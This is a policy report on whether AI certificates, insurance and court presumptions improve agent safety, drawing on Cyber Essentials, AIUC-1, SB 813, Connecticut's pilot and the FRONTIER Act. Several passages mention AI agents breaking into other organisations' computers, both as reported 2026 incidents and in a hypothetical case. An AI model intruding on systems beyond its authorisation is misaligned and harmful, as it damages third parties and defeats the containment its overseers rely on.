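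Other evidence suggests that the controls themselves work. DSIT cites a 2015 study in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, while none were mitigated without them. This is evidence for the controls but not necessarily for the certificate, because an organisation can adopt the controls without getting certified, or describe them inaccurately in its self-assessment.

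Incidents can also lead organisations to adopt controls. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviewed the same organisations more than once and found that those that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to have improved on all five controls by the next interview. Recently attacked organisations may therefore be over-represented among those that adopt the controls, which would make the scheme look less effective than it is.

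The insurer could reduce the uncertainty with information that the scheme already collects. In DSIT's survey, 35% of users said their main reason for first getting certified was that a government contract required it. These organisations didn't necessarily care more about security than others. If they also made far fewer claims than uncertified organisations of the same size and type, more of the difference could be attributed to certification itself. Comparing the basic level with Cyber Essentials Plus would help show whether independent testing adds anything.

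In a small sample of 53 organisations from DSIT's survey that had the information-security certificate ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. They may have had other protections, so they were not necessarily less secure. But a buyer who needs a particular safeguard should ask about it by name, even if the vendor has a certificate for managing security as a whole.

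### What the better schemes have in common

| Scheme | Who checked members | Penalty for falling short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mostly the sites themselves | Loss of the seal, reportedly used twice in ten years | Members more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy |
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | The companies themselves | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster than non-members |
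| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | No clear penalty | 7.7 points less time out of compliance |
| Cyber Essentials | Certification bodies, with independent tests only at the higher level | Loss of contracts that require it | 80% fewer insurance claims, without allowing for who joined |

Outside checks are the clearest difference between the schemes that did well and those that did badly. BBBOnLine's local bureaux fit this pattern. Potoski and Prakash suggest that audits deter deliberate violations and that a management system catches those caused by ignorance, though they had no direct evidence for either mechanism. But Gujarat's old system also had outside auditors, who passed most illegal readings. With so few schemes, and a different outcome for each, other explanations are possible.

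The evidence on penalties is less clear. ISO 14001 had no obvious way to punish members that ignored its standards, yet its results were good. But government inspectors, who could fine the plants, had already visited the average facility about twice in 1995 and 1996. The certificate may have worked partly because plants that neglected their management systems risked trouble with regulators.

According to King's article, effective schemes share several features, including pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation and, often, third-party compliance checks. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's own safety institute, which other research had judged highly successful. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

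AIUC-1 has outside auditors and regular technical tests, so it starts from a stronger position than TRUSTe or the early Responsible Care. But an AI agent that handles refunds usually has no equivalent of an air-quality inspector. If the agent's certifier is lenient, nobody else is likely to measure how often the agent fails, and the vendor is unlikely to be fined for a fault its customers never notice.

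### When a certified AI company has an incident

A serious incident at one certified firm wouldn't show that certification has no effect. Suppose an AI laboratory with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate discovers that one of its agents has broken into another company's computers. Critics could call the certificate worthless, but the incident would prove only that it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. That is already clear from the standard, which sets no maximum rate of failure.

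If certification halved a laboratory's chance of a serious incident from 20% a year to 10%, five out of 50 certified laboratories would still have an incident in an average year, compared with ten out of 50 uncertified ones. Someone who read only about those five would not learn that certification had prevented incidents at five others.

Comparing incident counts at certified and uncertified laboratories could also mislead. A large laboratory is more likely to have a certificate, but it also runs more agents, gives them harder tasks and has more staff looking for problems. It could report the most incidents even if each of its agents were safer than average. A fair comparison would divide incidents by the amount of work the agents did and allow for laboratories that don't look for incidents or don't disclose them.

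A single incident can still reveal something about a certificate. Investigators would first check whether the certificate was valid on the day and covered the system involved, since a certificate for a commercial product may not extend to the company's research systems. They would then ask whether the company had followed its own procedures. If it had, the standard probably requires too little. If the procedures had existed only on paper since before the last audit, the auditor missed something important.

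### A fair comparison for AI agents

A certifier could test whether certification makes agents safer by randomly choosing half of 400 vendors that have applied to audit first, while the other half waits six months. Testers who didn't know which group an agent belonged to would attack all 400 vendors' agents at the start and again just before the second group's audits. Because both groups wanted the certificate, any difference between them at the end would come from the audit and the repairs it prompted. A certifier with a waiting list could do this without delaying anyone unnecessarily.

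A buyer only needs to know whether certified agents are safer, which is easier to find out than why. Testers could attack certified and uncertified agents that do the same job and compare the failure rates. The attacks would need to be ones that the certification tests didn't include, since vendors will already have fixed the faults those tests found.

Either comparison needs enough agents to distinguish a real difference from luck. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of agents that fail in each group, the number needed in each group is roughly

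n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If testers can trick 20% of uncertified agents and 10% of certified ones into paying a wrongful refund, a study needs about 200 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the study instead counts serious incidents in real use, and these happen to 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones each year, it needs about 2,300 in each group. Testing could therefore produce a result fairly soon, while a study of real incidents would probably require several certifiers or insurers to pool their records.

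Insurers seem well placed to supply those records, as they were for Cyber Essentials. AIUC's claims records may not help much, because it sells insurance to companies with certified agents, so it has no uncertified group to compare them with. Armilla has the same problem if, as it says, every policy includes a certification. A carrier that also insures uncertified agents through other firms could make the comparison. None of the studies above compares insured firms with uninsured ones. Claims records can't be used for this, because uninsured companies don't file claims. The comparison would require incident reports from both groups.

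For each agent, the carrier would need to record the date and scope of any certificate, the number of tasks the agent handled, and every claim, including refused ones. It would also need the deductible, since a vendor that pays the first $100,000 of each loss will make fewer claims than one that pays the first $5,000, even if their agents fail equally often. The certifier would have to supply the names of vendors that applied but failed or gave up. Without those names, nobody could tell whether the audit had screened out the unsafe agents or their vendors had never applied.

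## Can insurance replace regulation, as some insurance startups claim?

AIUC argues that insurance can do much of what people expect from regulation, though nobody has yet compared the safety records of insured and uninsured AI companies. Its 2025 essay *Underwriting Superintelligence* says that insurance, standards and audits together move faster than regulation and are more enforceable than voluntary commitments. The essay describes major regulation as slow and written by officials without technical expertise. Voluntary commitments are quicker, but a company that breaks one may face no penalty.

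AIUC still wants the government to play a role. In the essay, it also asks for insurance mandates and a government backstop, in which the state pays part of a loss that is too large for private insurers. AIUC has suggested that private insurers cover the first $10 billion or more, and it leaves some security risks to the state. It argues that markets should lead regulation, so a vendor that presents its insurance policy as a reason to have no public rules is going further than AIUC does.

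### How a policy could make an agent safer

Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large companies, and that they have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get coverage.

Suppose a retailer won't buy a refund agent unless the vendor is insured. The insurer requires the vendor to meet a standard, so the vendor adds a refund limit. Testers then attack the agent, and the insurer uses the results to set the premium, charging less if the vendor fixes the faults they found. The insurer pays if the agent still fails, so it has a reason to study the failure and ask for a better safeguard next year. Kvist told Fortune that this financial incentive is the purpose of the arrangement.

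Markets can move faster than most legislatures. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to cover copyright claims against customers over their use of its AI tools, and within months companies from OpenAI to Adobe were making similar promises. But these were promises to pay legal costs, which a competitor could match without making its model any safer.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist also concede that good models of the risks from the most advanced AI systems are critical but missing. Without such models, they write, insurers can't effectively reward good behaviour or help to credibly signal a product's quality. A customer who treats "insured" as proof of safety is therefore assuming that the insurer has solved a problem that AIUC says it is still working on.

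In *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* (Dawson and Wahl, 2026), Armilla makes the more modest claim that insurance works as a guardrail alongside laws while policymakers are still writing them. According to Dawson and Wahl, Armilla bases its decisions on evidence such as outside evaluations and alignment with ISO/IEC 42001. Its policies therefore still depend on the quality of that evidence.

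Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for its mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

An invented example shows when that could happen. Each year, a vendor's agent has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss, so the expected loss is $100,000. A safeguard that costs $40,000 a year would remove the risk. It is worth buying from society's point of view, but the vendor will buy it only if it saves the vendor more than $40,000 a year.

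| The vendor's situation | What the safeguard saves the vendor each year | Does the vendor buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, and able to pay the full $10 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, with only $1 million to lose | $10,000 | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium that reflects the safeguard | $100,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured, with a premium based only on revenue and industry | Nothing | No |
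| Fully insured, with a premium that reflects the safeguard, but legally liable for only a fifth of the loss | $20,000 | No |

Insurance makes the vendor with only $1 million more careful, provided that the insurer can recognise the safeguard and lowers the premium for it. If the insurer ignores the safeguard, a vendor that could have paid for its own mistakes becomes less careful once it is insured. Even a good insurer has no reason to care about harm that nobody can make the vendor pay for.

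### Fires, electrical goods and cars

Trout, Dattani and Kvist write that Benjamin Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives". Franklin and other leading citizens founded the Philadelphia Contributionship in 1752 as a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. Two of the city's most noted master builders surveyed houses before the directors decided whether to insure them and at what rate. According to The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Surveying the Present*, brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a door onto a railed roof got the lowest rates, and wooden houses with wooden partitions got the highest. From 1769 the company refused to insure wooden houses, which encouraged people to build in brick, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*.

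But the city also had other protection against fire. Founders Online's *Articles of the Union Fire Company* dates the rules of Franklin's volunteer fire brigade to December 1736, more than 15 years before the insurer opened. By the early nineteenth century, a more reliable water supply and better equipment were also helping the city fight fires. In 1871 Philadelphia created a municipal fire department, which answered calls whether or not the owner had insurance. A wooden house that an insurer refuses to cover can still burn and set fire to the one next door.

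Customers who dislike an insurer's rules can also go elsewhere. In 1781 the Contributionship stopped insuring houses with shade trees because the trees could feed a fire. Owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival insurer three years later. An AI insurer that requires human approval for every large refund could lose vendors in the same way.

Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began in 1894, but today manufacturers pay for its tests. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at LawAI, thinks this still works because buyers of electrical goods are usually the people the goods could hurt, so they want rigorous tests.

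Governments gave the insurers' rules legal force. In 1896, fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes. As CSIS explains, these codes become binding only when a state or local government adopts them. Most governments do, partly because insurers consider how strictly each community enforces its code. Adoption made rules written by private experts apply even to people who would never have agreed to them voluntarily.

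Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. Trout, Dattani and Kvist say that its crash ratings and its lobbying for airbags contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. They also point out that its founding came nearly a decade before the federal government acted. But the institute existed for only the last four decades of that century, and its founding date doesn't show when it began rating cars, so neither the 90% fall nor the early founding shows how much of the improvement the institute caused.

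The law was also partly why car insurers had so much money at stake. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. When insurers wanted airbags in all new cars, they lobbied the government to require them.

Who chooses the inspector also matters for AI. Philadelphia's homeowners probably paid for their surveys out of a ten-shilling deposit, but the insurer chose the surveyor and would lose money if the surveyor missed a hazard. An AI vendor also pays for its AIUC-1 audit, but it chooses the auditor, and the auditor doesn't pay claims. The historical record therefore supports AIUC's view that insurers can write useful standards and pay for good tests, but it gives much less support to the idea that they can do so without the law.

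### Why cyber insurers did little for security

Cyber insurance is a more recent test of the idea. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market. Government and industry both hoped that insurers would reward good security with lower premiums. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this didn't happen. Most insurers asked companies to fill in long questionnaires, then based the premium on revenue and industry. A company could truthfully say that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly. A company also had little financial reason to improve its security if doing so didn't lower the premium, as in the fourth row of the table.

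Insurers had commercial reasons not to look more closely. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that clients and brokers wanted quick, unintrusive assessments, so a strict insurer risked losing business to a lenient one. Insurers also struggled to learn from their own claims. The lawyers they supplied after an incident sometimes kept details of a company's safeguards out of the record, in case they helped someone sue. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected surge in ransomware claims led insurers to double or triple many premiums.

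In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously and now agree on requiring some controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Trout also says that live AI systems, unlike nuclear power plants, are cheap to attack in tests. AIUC and Armilla both test the systems they certify, which is an improvement on a questionnaire, but testing makes agents safer only if the carriers use the results to decide whom to cover and at what price.

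Trout also points out that American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums in claims in 2017, despite two major attacks that year. But this doesn't rebut Schwarcz and Wolff's argument, because they accept that crude pricing can keep insurers solvent. An insurer can correctly predict how often its clients will suffer attacks without doing anything to reduce them.

Even crude premiums might discourage companies from deploying risky systems too widely, since larger companies pay more, but the effect is probably small at today's prices. According to Trout, technology companies typically pay 0.3% to 3% of the coverage limit for insurance against their professional errors. A $5 million policy would therefore cost $15,000 to $150,000 a year, which is unlikely to stop a well-funded vendor from selling more agents.

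Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that governments should start requiring audits, tests and reports of AI incidents now. The United States hoped for a decade that insurers would collect data on cyberattacks, then passed a law in 2022 on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. But a regulator can require every company to report its incidents, whereas an insurer sees only what its own clients tell it. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) views cyber insurers more favorably, crediting their caution with making multi-factor authentication common, but also concludes that insurers couldn't entirely replace regulators.

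### People who never bought the product

A retailer can refuse to buy an unsafe agent, but people who have no dealings with the vendor can't protect themselves this way. Weil gives the example of a rogue AI model that attacks a company's computers without harming its own developer or user. Customers may not pay much extra to prevent an attack on someone else.

Liability insurance can help reduce harm to outsiders, because an insurer that expects claims from them will want the developer to prevent those claims. But first the law has to make the developer liable. In 2025 comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) objected that the draft wrongly suggested insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose. LawAI said insurance probably won't work without liability.

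Even when companies are liable for harm, insurers can save more money by hiring lawyers than by preventing accidents. Trout considers this the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail. One remedy is no-fault liability, under which victims don't have to prove that the company was careless. After the law made American employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though improvements in machinery also contributed.

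Some harms rarely lead to claims under any liability rule. If an AI agent wrongly refused $12 refunds to 100,000 shoppers, they would lose $1.2 million in total, but few would sue over $12. Unless a lawyer brought a class action, the insurer might never pay anything and would have no reason to demand a fix. A consumer protection agency could order a fix without waiting for a lawsuit.

### Losses that no insurer could pay

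A single fire in 1740 ruined an insurer that had opened in Charleston, South Carolina, five years earlier. AI insurers face a similar danger because so many agents depend on the same few models. The worst losses could also far exceed any private fund. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more.

An insurer has little financial reason to reduce the risk of losses far above its policy limit. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer has a $2 billion policy. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $2 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $50 million a year and the insurer's expected payout by $1 million. If the safeguard cost $10 million a year, the insurer wouldn't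 offer a large enough discount to make the developer buy it.

Weil replies that many precautions prevent both ordinary and catastrophic losses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Weil argues that the weakened safeguards and failed containment behind that breach would also be involved in the gravest scenarios. An insurer that required better containment to avoid ordinary claims would therefore reduce the larger risk too. That is plausible for containment, but less so for other safeguards. Stopping a model from helping someone make a biological weapon does little to reduce everyday claims, so insurers would have less reason to pay for it.

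A government backstop would keep insurers in the market, as one did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many insurers stopped or sharply limited terrorism coverage. But it wouldn't give them a reason to prevent losses the state had agreed to pay. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop creates severe moral hazard.

### Where Trout expects insurance to work

Trout's 2025 paper lists AIUC as the author's affiliation, although AIUC didn't fund the research. The paper's conclusions are not especially favorable to the company's main product.

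Trout expects insurance to do the most good where companies would otherwise take far too little care, mainly with catastrophes that harm outsiders. Companies tend to neglect rare disasters and couldn't pay for the worst ones. Insurance should help much less with small, frequent product failures, because unhappy customers already give vendors a reason to improve. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. According to Trout, insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse, but it appears to have reduced catastrophic pollution such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks.

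A refund agent occasionally paying the wrong person is one of the frequent, small failures, and its vendor's policy is also likely to be small. People in the insurance industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million, and AIUC's highest stated limit is half that. In AIUC's favour, Trout finds that specialist insurers are often good at preventing losses. A vendor may also value the testing even if the insurance adds little.

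Trout doesn't think compulsory insurance would necessarily help. A badly designed mandate would require many developers and their business customers to carry policies of around $100 million, with plenty of exclusions. Large companies could satisfy it with a captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it and so is hardly an independent check. Trout expects this mandate to do little or nothing for safety.

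Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few companies building the most advanced models. They would have to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance for specified catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure, without using captives or excluding the main dangers. Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would offer this. For a few hundred million dollars of cover, they might charge 6–10% of the limit a year, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. Above about $500 million, Trout expects the market to fail.

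The AI companies would therefore need to form a mutual insurer, much as nuclear operators did, and lend it engineers who understand the technology. Trout expects a mutual to charge less and invest more in safety, because any savings would go back to the AI companies that own it. If the companies refused to form one, the government could make insurers pool their money to cover them. Either way, the state would have to create the market before insurers could regulate anything, which is very different from a start-up voluntarily buying a policy to reassure customers.

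### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

In July 2026, Weil proposed compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that governments would license to certify AI developers. Weil mainly objects that developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. An insurer could hire the same experts, but it would lose money if they were wrong. It could also require fixes during the policy and reassess the developer before a major new training run. With compulsory insurance, developers would remain legally liable for harm, whereas some IVO proposals would shield them.

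The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil says officials could do both without judging which AI models are safe. That seems too optimistic about setting the minimum, because officials can't sensibly choose between $100 million and $10 billion without some idea of how much damage a model could do.

Weil accepts that premiums would hardly reflect the most extreme risks, because no insurer could pay for them. The proposal would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. The government would keep direct oversight of the risks that premiums largely miss. Disclosure would be much more useful than a statement that a company is "insured", because an official could see whether the insurer had tested the developer's safeguards or only looked at its revenue. Weil compares these disclosures to the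 rates and policy forms that insurers already file with state regulators. The proposal doesn't specify how much of an assessment customers would see.

Weil is more confident than Trout that private insurers would offer enough cover at sensible prices. Weil argues that insurers don't need to know the exact probability of a disaster. They only need to set a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and an insurer that charges too little will lose money on claims. Insurers have covered new risks before, including satellites and nuclear reactors. Nuclear insurers also estimated the risk better than the government did. According to Trout, in the 1970s they expected about one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000 years.

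But Trout notes that early nuclear plants couldn't get insurance until the government intervened, so nuclear power isn't a clear case of a market working alone. Trout also warns that insurers in a new, competitive market may deliberately charge too little to win customers and gather data. They would eventually lose money by underpricing frequent accidents, but an insurer that underprices a once-in-50-years disaster could look successful for decades.

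### What could an insured vendor be excused from?

Suppose a regulator is considering two rules that would require companies selling AI refund agents to test them before release and to report serious failures. A vendor with a voluntary insurance policy asks to be exempt from both rules, saying its insurer already oversees it.

The regulator could reasonably accept the insurer's tests instead of ordering new ones if it could see the results and the policy covered the failures the rule was meant to prevent. Repeating good tests would waste money. The regulator would also want to know that a failure would cost the insurer enough for the insurer to care about the results.

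The case for excusing the vendor from reporting is much weaker. An insurer may prefer to keep failures confidential to avoid more lawsuits, but then other vendors can't learn from those failures. If officials left all this to insurers, they might also never develop the expertise to notice an insurer's mistakes. Trout calls this a very warranted concern, but argues that private and public regulation can strengthen each other.

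A voluntary policy doesn't justify dropping either rule for the rest of the industry, because some vendors won't buy one. Trout expects overconfident companies to buy less insurance than they should, and those are probably the companies that most need supervision. Some careful vendors may also be unable to buy a policy. CSIS describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" when they exclude AI instead of offering to cover companies that meet certain conditions. Vendors refused outright don't learn what they would have to fix to get coverage.

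CSIS also asks who should decide how safe an agent has to be. Insurers answer to their owners and don't have to consider harm that won't cost them money. Paying for one wrongful refund in 1,000 may be a sensible business decision for an insurer, but the shoppers affected had no say in it.

Insurers' records could still help regulators write better rules. If claims data showed that a particular limit on automatic refunds halved losses, a regulator could require every vendor to adopt that limit, including those without insurance.

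## What legal weight do the marks carry, and who answers when they mislead?

Some legislatures have considered giving vendors with the right certificate some protection in court.

Suppose a hardware shop's AI agent tells a customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix. The customer mixes them, ends up in hospital and sues the company that sold the agent. In an ordinary negligence case, the customer has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The company produces a certificate, which could affect the case in one of three ways:

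- A full shield ends the case once the company shows that it held the certificate, however careless it was.
- With a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the company took reasonable care until the customer produces evidence that it didn't.
- If the certificate is only evidence of care, the judge or jury weighs it along with everything else, such as complaints the company ignored.

### California drops its shield

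California's SB 813 began by making certification a full defense against liability and ended by giving it the weakest of these effects. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis, describes an early version in which the state attorney general would have designated private certifiers. Anyone sued over an injury or property damage could have escaped liability by showing that the AI was certified at the time, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The staff gave the example of a company that buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on public streets anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't have held the company or the developer liable.

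Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to replace the shield with a presumption of due care. The presumption protected only developers, and the other side could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". That standard is fairly easy to meet. An email showing that the vendor knew about the dangerous advice would probably have been enough. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) shows that the presumption was still in the bill in May 2025. By July 2026, the version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) no longer had a liability shield.

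Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Some accounts of the bill are out of date, including a July essay by LawAI's Gabriel Weil that described it as having failed. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause mentions only that an audit was performed, so an injured customer could point to an audit that found a fault the vendor never fixed, and a vendor could point to a clean one.

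This probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the original shield, had told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the requirements for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Companies do not have to hire an IVO. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

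An IVO can charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but its fee can't depend on the result. It still has a reason to be lenient, because it may hope for repeat business, as the credit rating agencies could under their 2008 agreement with New York. The state agency must say publicly that its criteria do not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system. A vendor that called its agent "approved by California" after an IVO's assessment would be making a false claim.

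### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme that runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to verify AI models. The programme replaces a similar pilot in SB 5, another of the state's 2026 AI laws, according to a bill analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

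An organisation that wants to become an IVO must name the harms it intends to prevent and define an acceptable level, a measurement method and a target for each risk. That is stricter than AIUC-1, which has no published pass mark. But each applicant proposes its own targets, so two approved IVOs could define safety quite differently.

A company can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage and the harm falls within the scope the state approved for that IVO. The law doesn't specify how much weight the court should give it. The jury could hear about the verification of the hardware shop's AI if the IVO had checked it for dangerous advice, but not if the IVO had checked only for data leaks.

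When the attorney general or a state agency brings an enforcement case, verification is inadmissible and creates no presumption or defence. A company also loses the benefit of verification in private lawsuits if it was reckless, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

If the refund agent overpays shoppers by $300,000 and the retailer sues the vendor, the loss is financial and probably doesn't count as property damage. Read literally, the law's limits would then keep an IVO's verification out of the case. Oddly, the vendor could still offer its AIUC-1 certificate under the ordinary rules of evidence, because the law covers only verification by approved IVOs.

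Connecticut gives companies more protection through a separate programme in SB 5, in which the state itself approves the company. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), companies that use AI can apply to the same department for a voluntary safe harbour, a legal protection for those that meet set conditions. An approved company is presumed to comply with consumer protection and data privacy laws, and has at least 10 days to fix a problem before the state takes action.

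The department must evaluate the IVO pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. Approving IVOs and verifying models will take some of that time, so the department will probably have few lawsuits, if any, to learn from.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on 23 July. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

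The requirement would apply to developers of the most computationally intensive models if, over three years, they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a federally licensed IVO to report at least every six months on whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A start-up selling refund agents would be far too small to be covered, but the company whose model it uses might be.

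The developer would choose and pay its IVO, but it couldn't hide a bad report from the Commerce Department, because the IVO would send each report to both at the same time. The department could also order extra assessments to check an IVO's findings. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. These rules address part of the issuer-pays problem that the state laws don't address.

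The bill does not protect developers from lawsuits. It would stop states from adding new requirements that developers undergo outside audits for catastrophic risks. California's and Connecticut's programmes might survive because they are voluntary, but a court could have to decide.

### Why reward certification in court?

Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813, has spent two years developing the independent verification organisation (IVO) model. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that governments can't keep pace with AI and that companies can't be trusted to grade their own work. Under its proposal, the government sets the safety outcomes, expert organisations check them, and companies volunteer in return for "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it". Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, but in 2025 it told the Senate committee that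 it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify as certifiers.

The case for outside verification became stronger in the summer of 2026. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public learned of recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies disclosed them. They also expect verification to help insurers, which have no trusted outside source on catastrophic AI risks. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, helped develop the IVO model.

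In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Hadfield argues that the government shouldn't simply run the tests itself, because adequate tests for the most powerful models do not exist yet and a market for verification would attract money and researchers to develop them. Hadfield thinks voluntary schemes are suitable for everyday risks, such as unreliable business agents, but that catastrophic risks are too serious for verification to be optional. The case for a market is a good argument for funding verification but a weaker one for protecting verified companies from lawsuits, because if the tests are still immature, passing them shouldn't decide a case.

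Weil objects that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the shield. An invented example shows how much this depends on the kind of protection. Each year, the hardware shop's vendor has a 5% chance of facing a $10 million injury claim. A safeguard costing $200,000 a year would cut that chance to 1%, but the certifier doesn't require it. The safeguard reduces expected claims by $400,000 a year, and the vendor's savings depend on how often injured customers win.

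| Effect of the certificate in court | Example | Customers' chance of winning | What the safeguard saves the vendor each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A vendor with no certificate | 60% | $240,000 |
| Evidence of care | Connecticut's pilot | 55% | $220,000 |
| Rebuttable presumption | SB 813 in May 2025 | 30% | $120,000 |
| Full shield | SB 813 in March 2025 | 0% | Nothing |

The vendor buys the safeguard in the first two cases but not in the last two. The percentages are guesses, and a presumption as weak as SB 813's might have had a much smaller effect. But the stronger the protection, the more the public depends on the certifier to identify every worthwhile safeguard.

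The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff made the same criticism, warning of a "check-the-box" approach in which developers have little reason to look for new risks once certified. They added that companies using a certified product would have a reason to avoid investigating it, because knowledge of a danger could be used to show they intended the harm. They also expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to win clients.

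Supporters answer that the government can revoke a lenient certifier's licence. Weil replies that spotting leniency takes the technical expertise that governments supposedly lack. If they had it, they would have less reason to outsource verification. Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will have to judge whether an IVO's risk targets make sense, and the law gives it only "available appropriations" to do so.

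### Credit for following a framework

Texas law can protect companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework, even if no one has certified them. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI intended to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a framework from the US standards agency NIST or another recognised risk-management framework.

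ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly count as a recognised framework, although the law doesn't name it. A certificate would help show compliance, but the company would still have to find the violation. That gives it a reason to keep looking for problems, which a full shield doesn't. The defence applies only to cases the state attorney general brings under the act, so it wouldn't stop the injured customer's lawsuit.

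Following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act. Article 40 reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, and it covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses.

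A vendor that writes "ISO/IEC 42001 certified, so EU AI Act compliant" is claiming something the certificate doesn't support. The act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, address the risks a particular product poses to people's health, safety and rights, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage risks in light of its own objectives. A company that makes hiring software can reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 paperwork when it prepares for the act, but it still has to show that the software meets the legal requirements.

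### When “certified” is misleading advertising

A company that exaggerates a certificate can get into legal trouble even if the certificate gives it no protection in court. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

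In 2014 the FTC acted against TRUSTe, whose privacy seal had appeared on a disproportionate number of untrustworthy sites. TRUSTe had told the public that it recertified every member annually, but the FTC alleged that it had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The case concerned TRUSTe's claim about its own checks, not the behaviour of the sites. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each alleged missed check.

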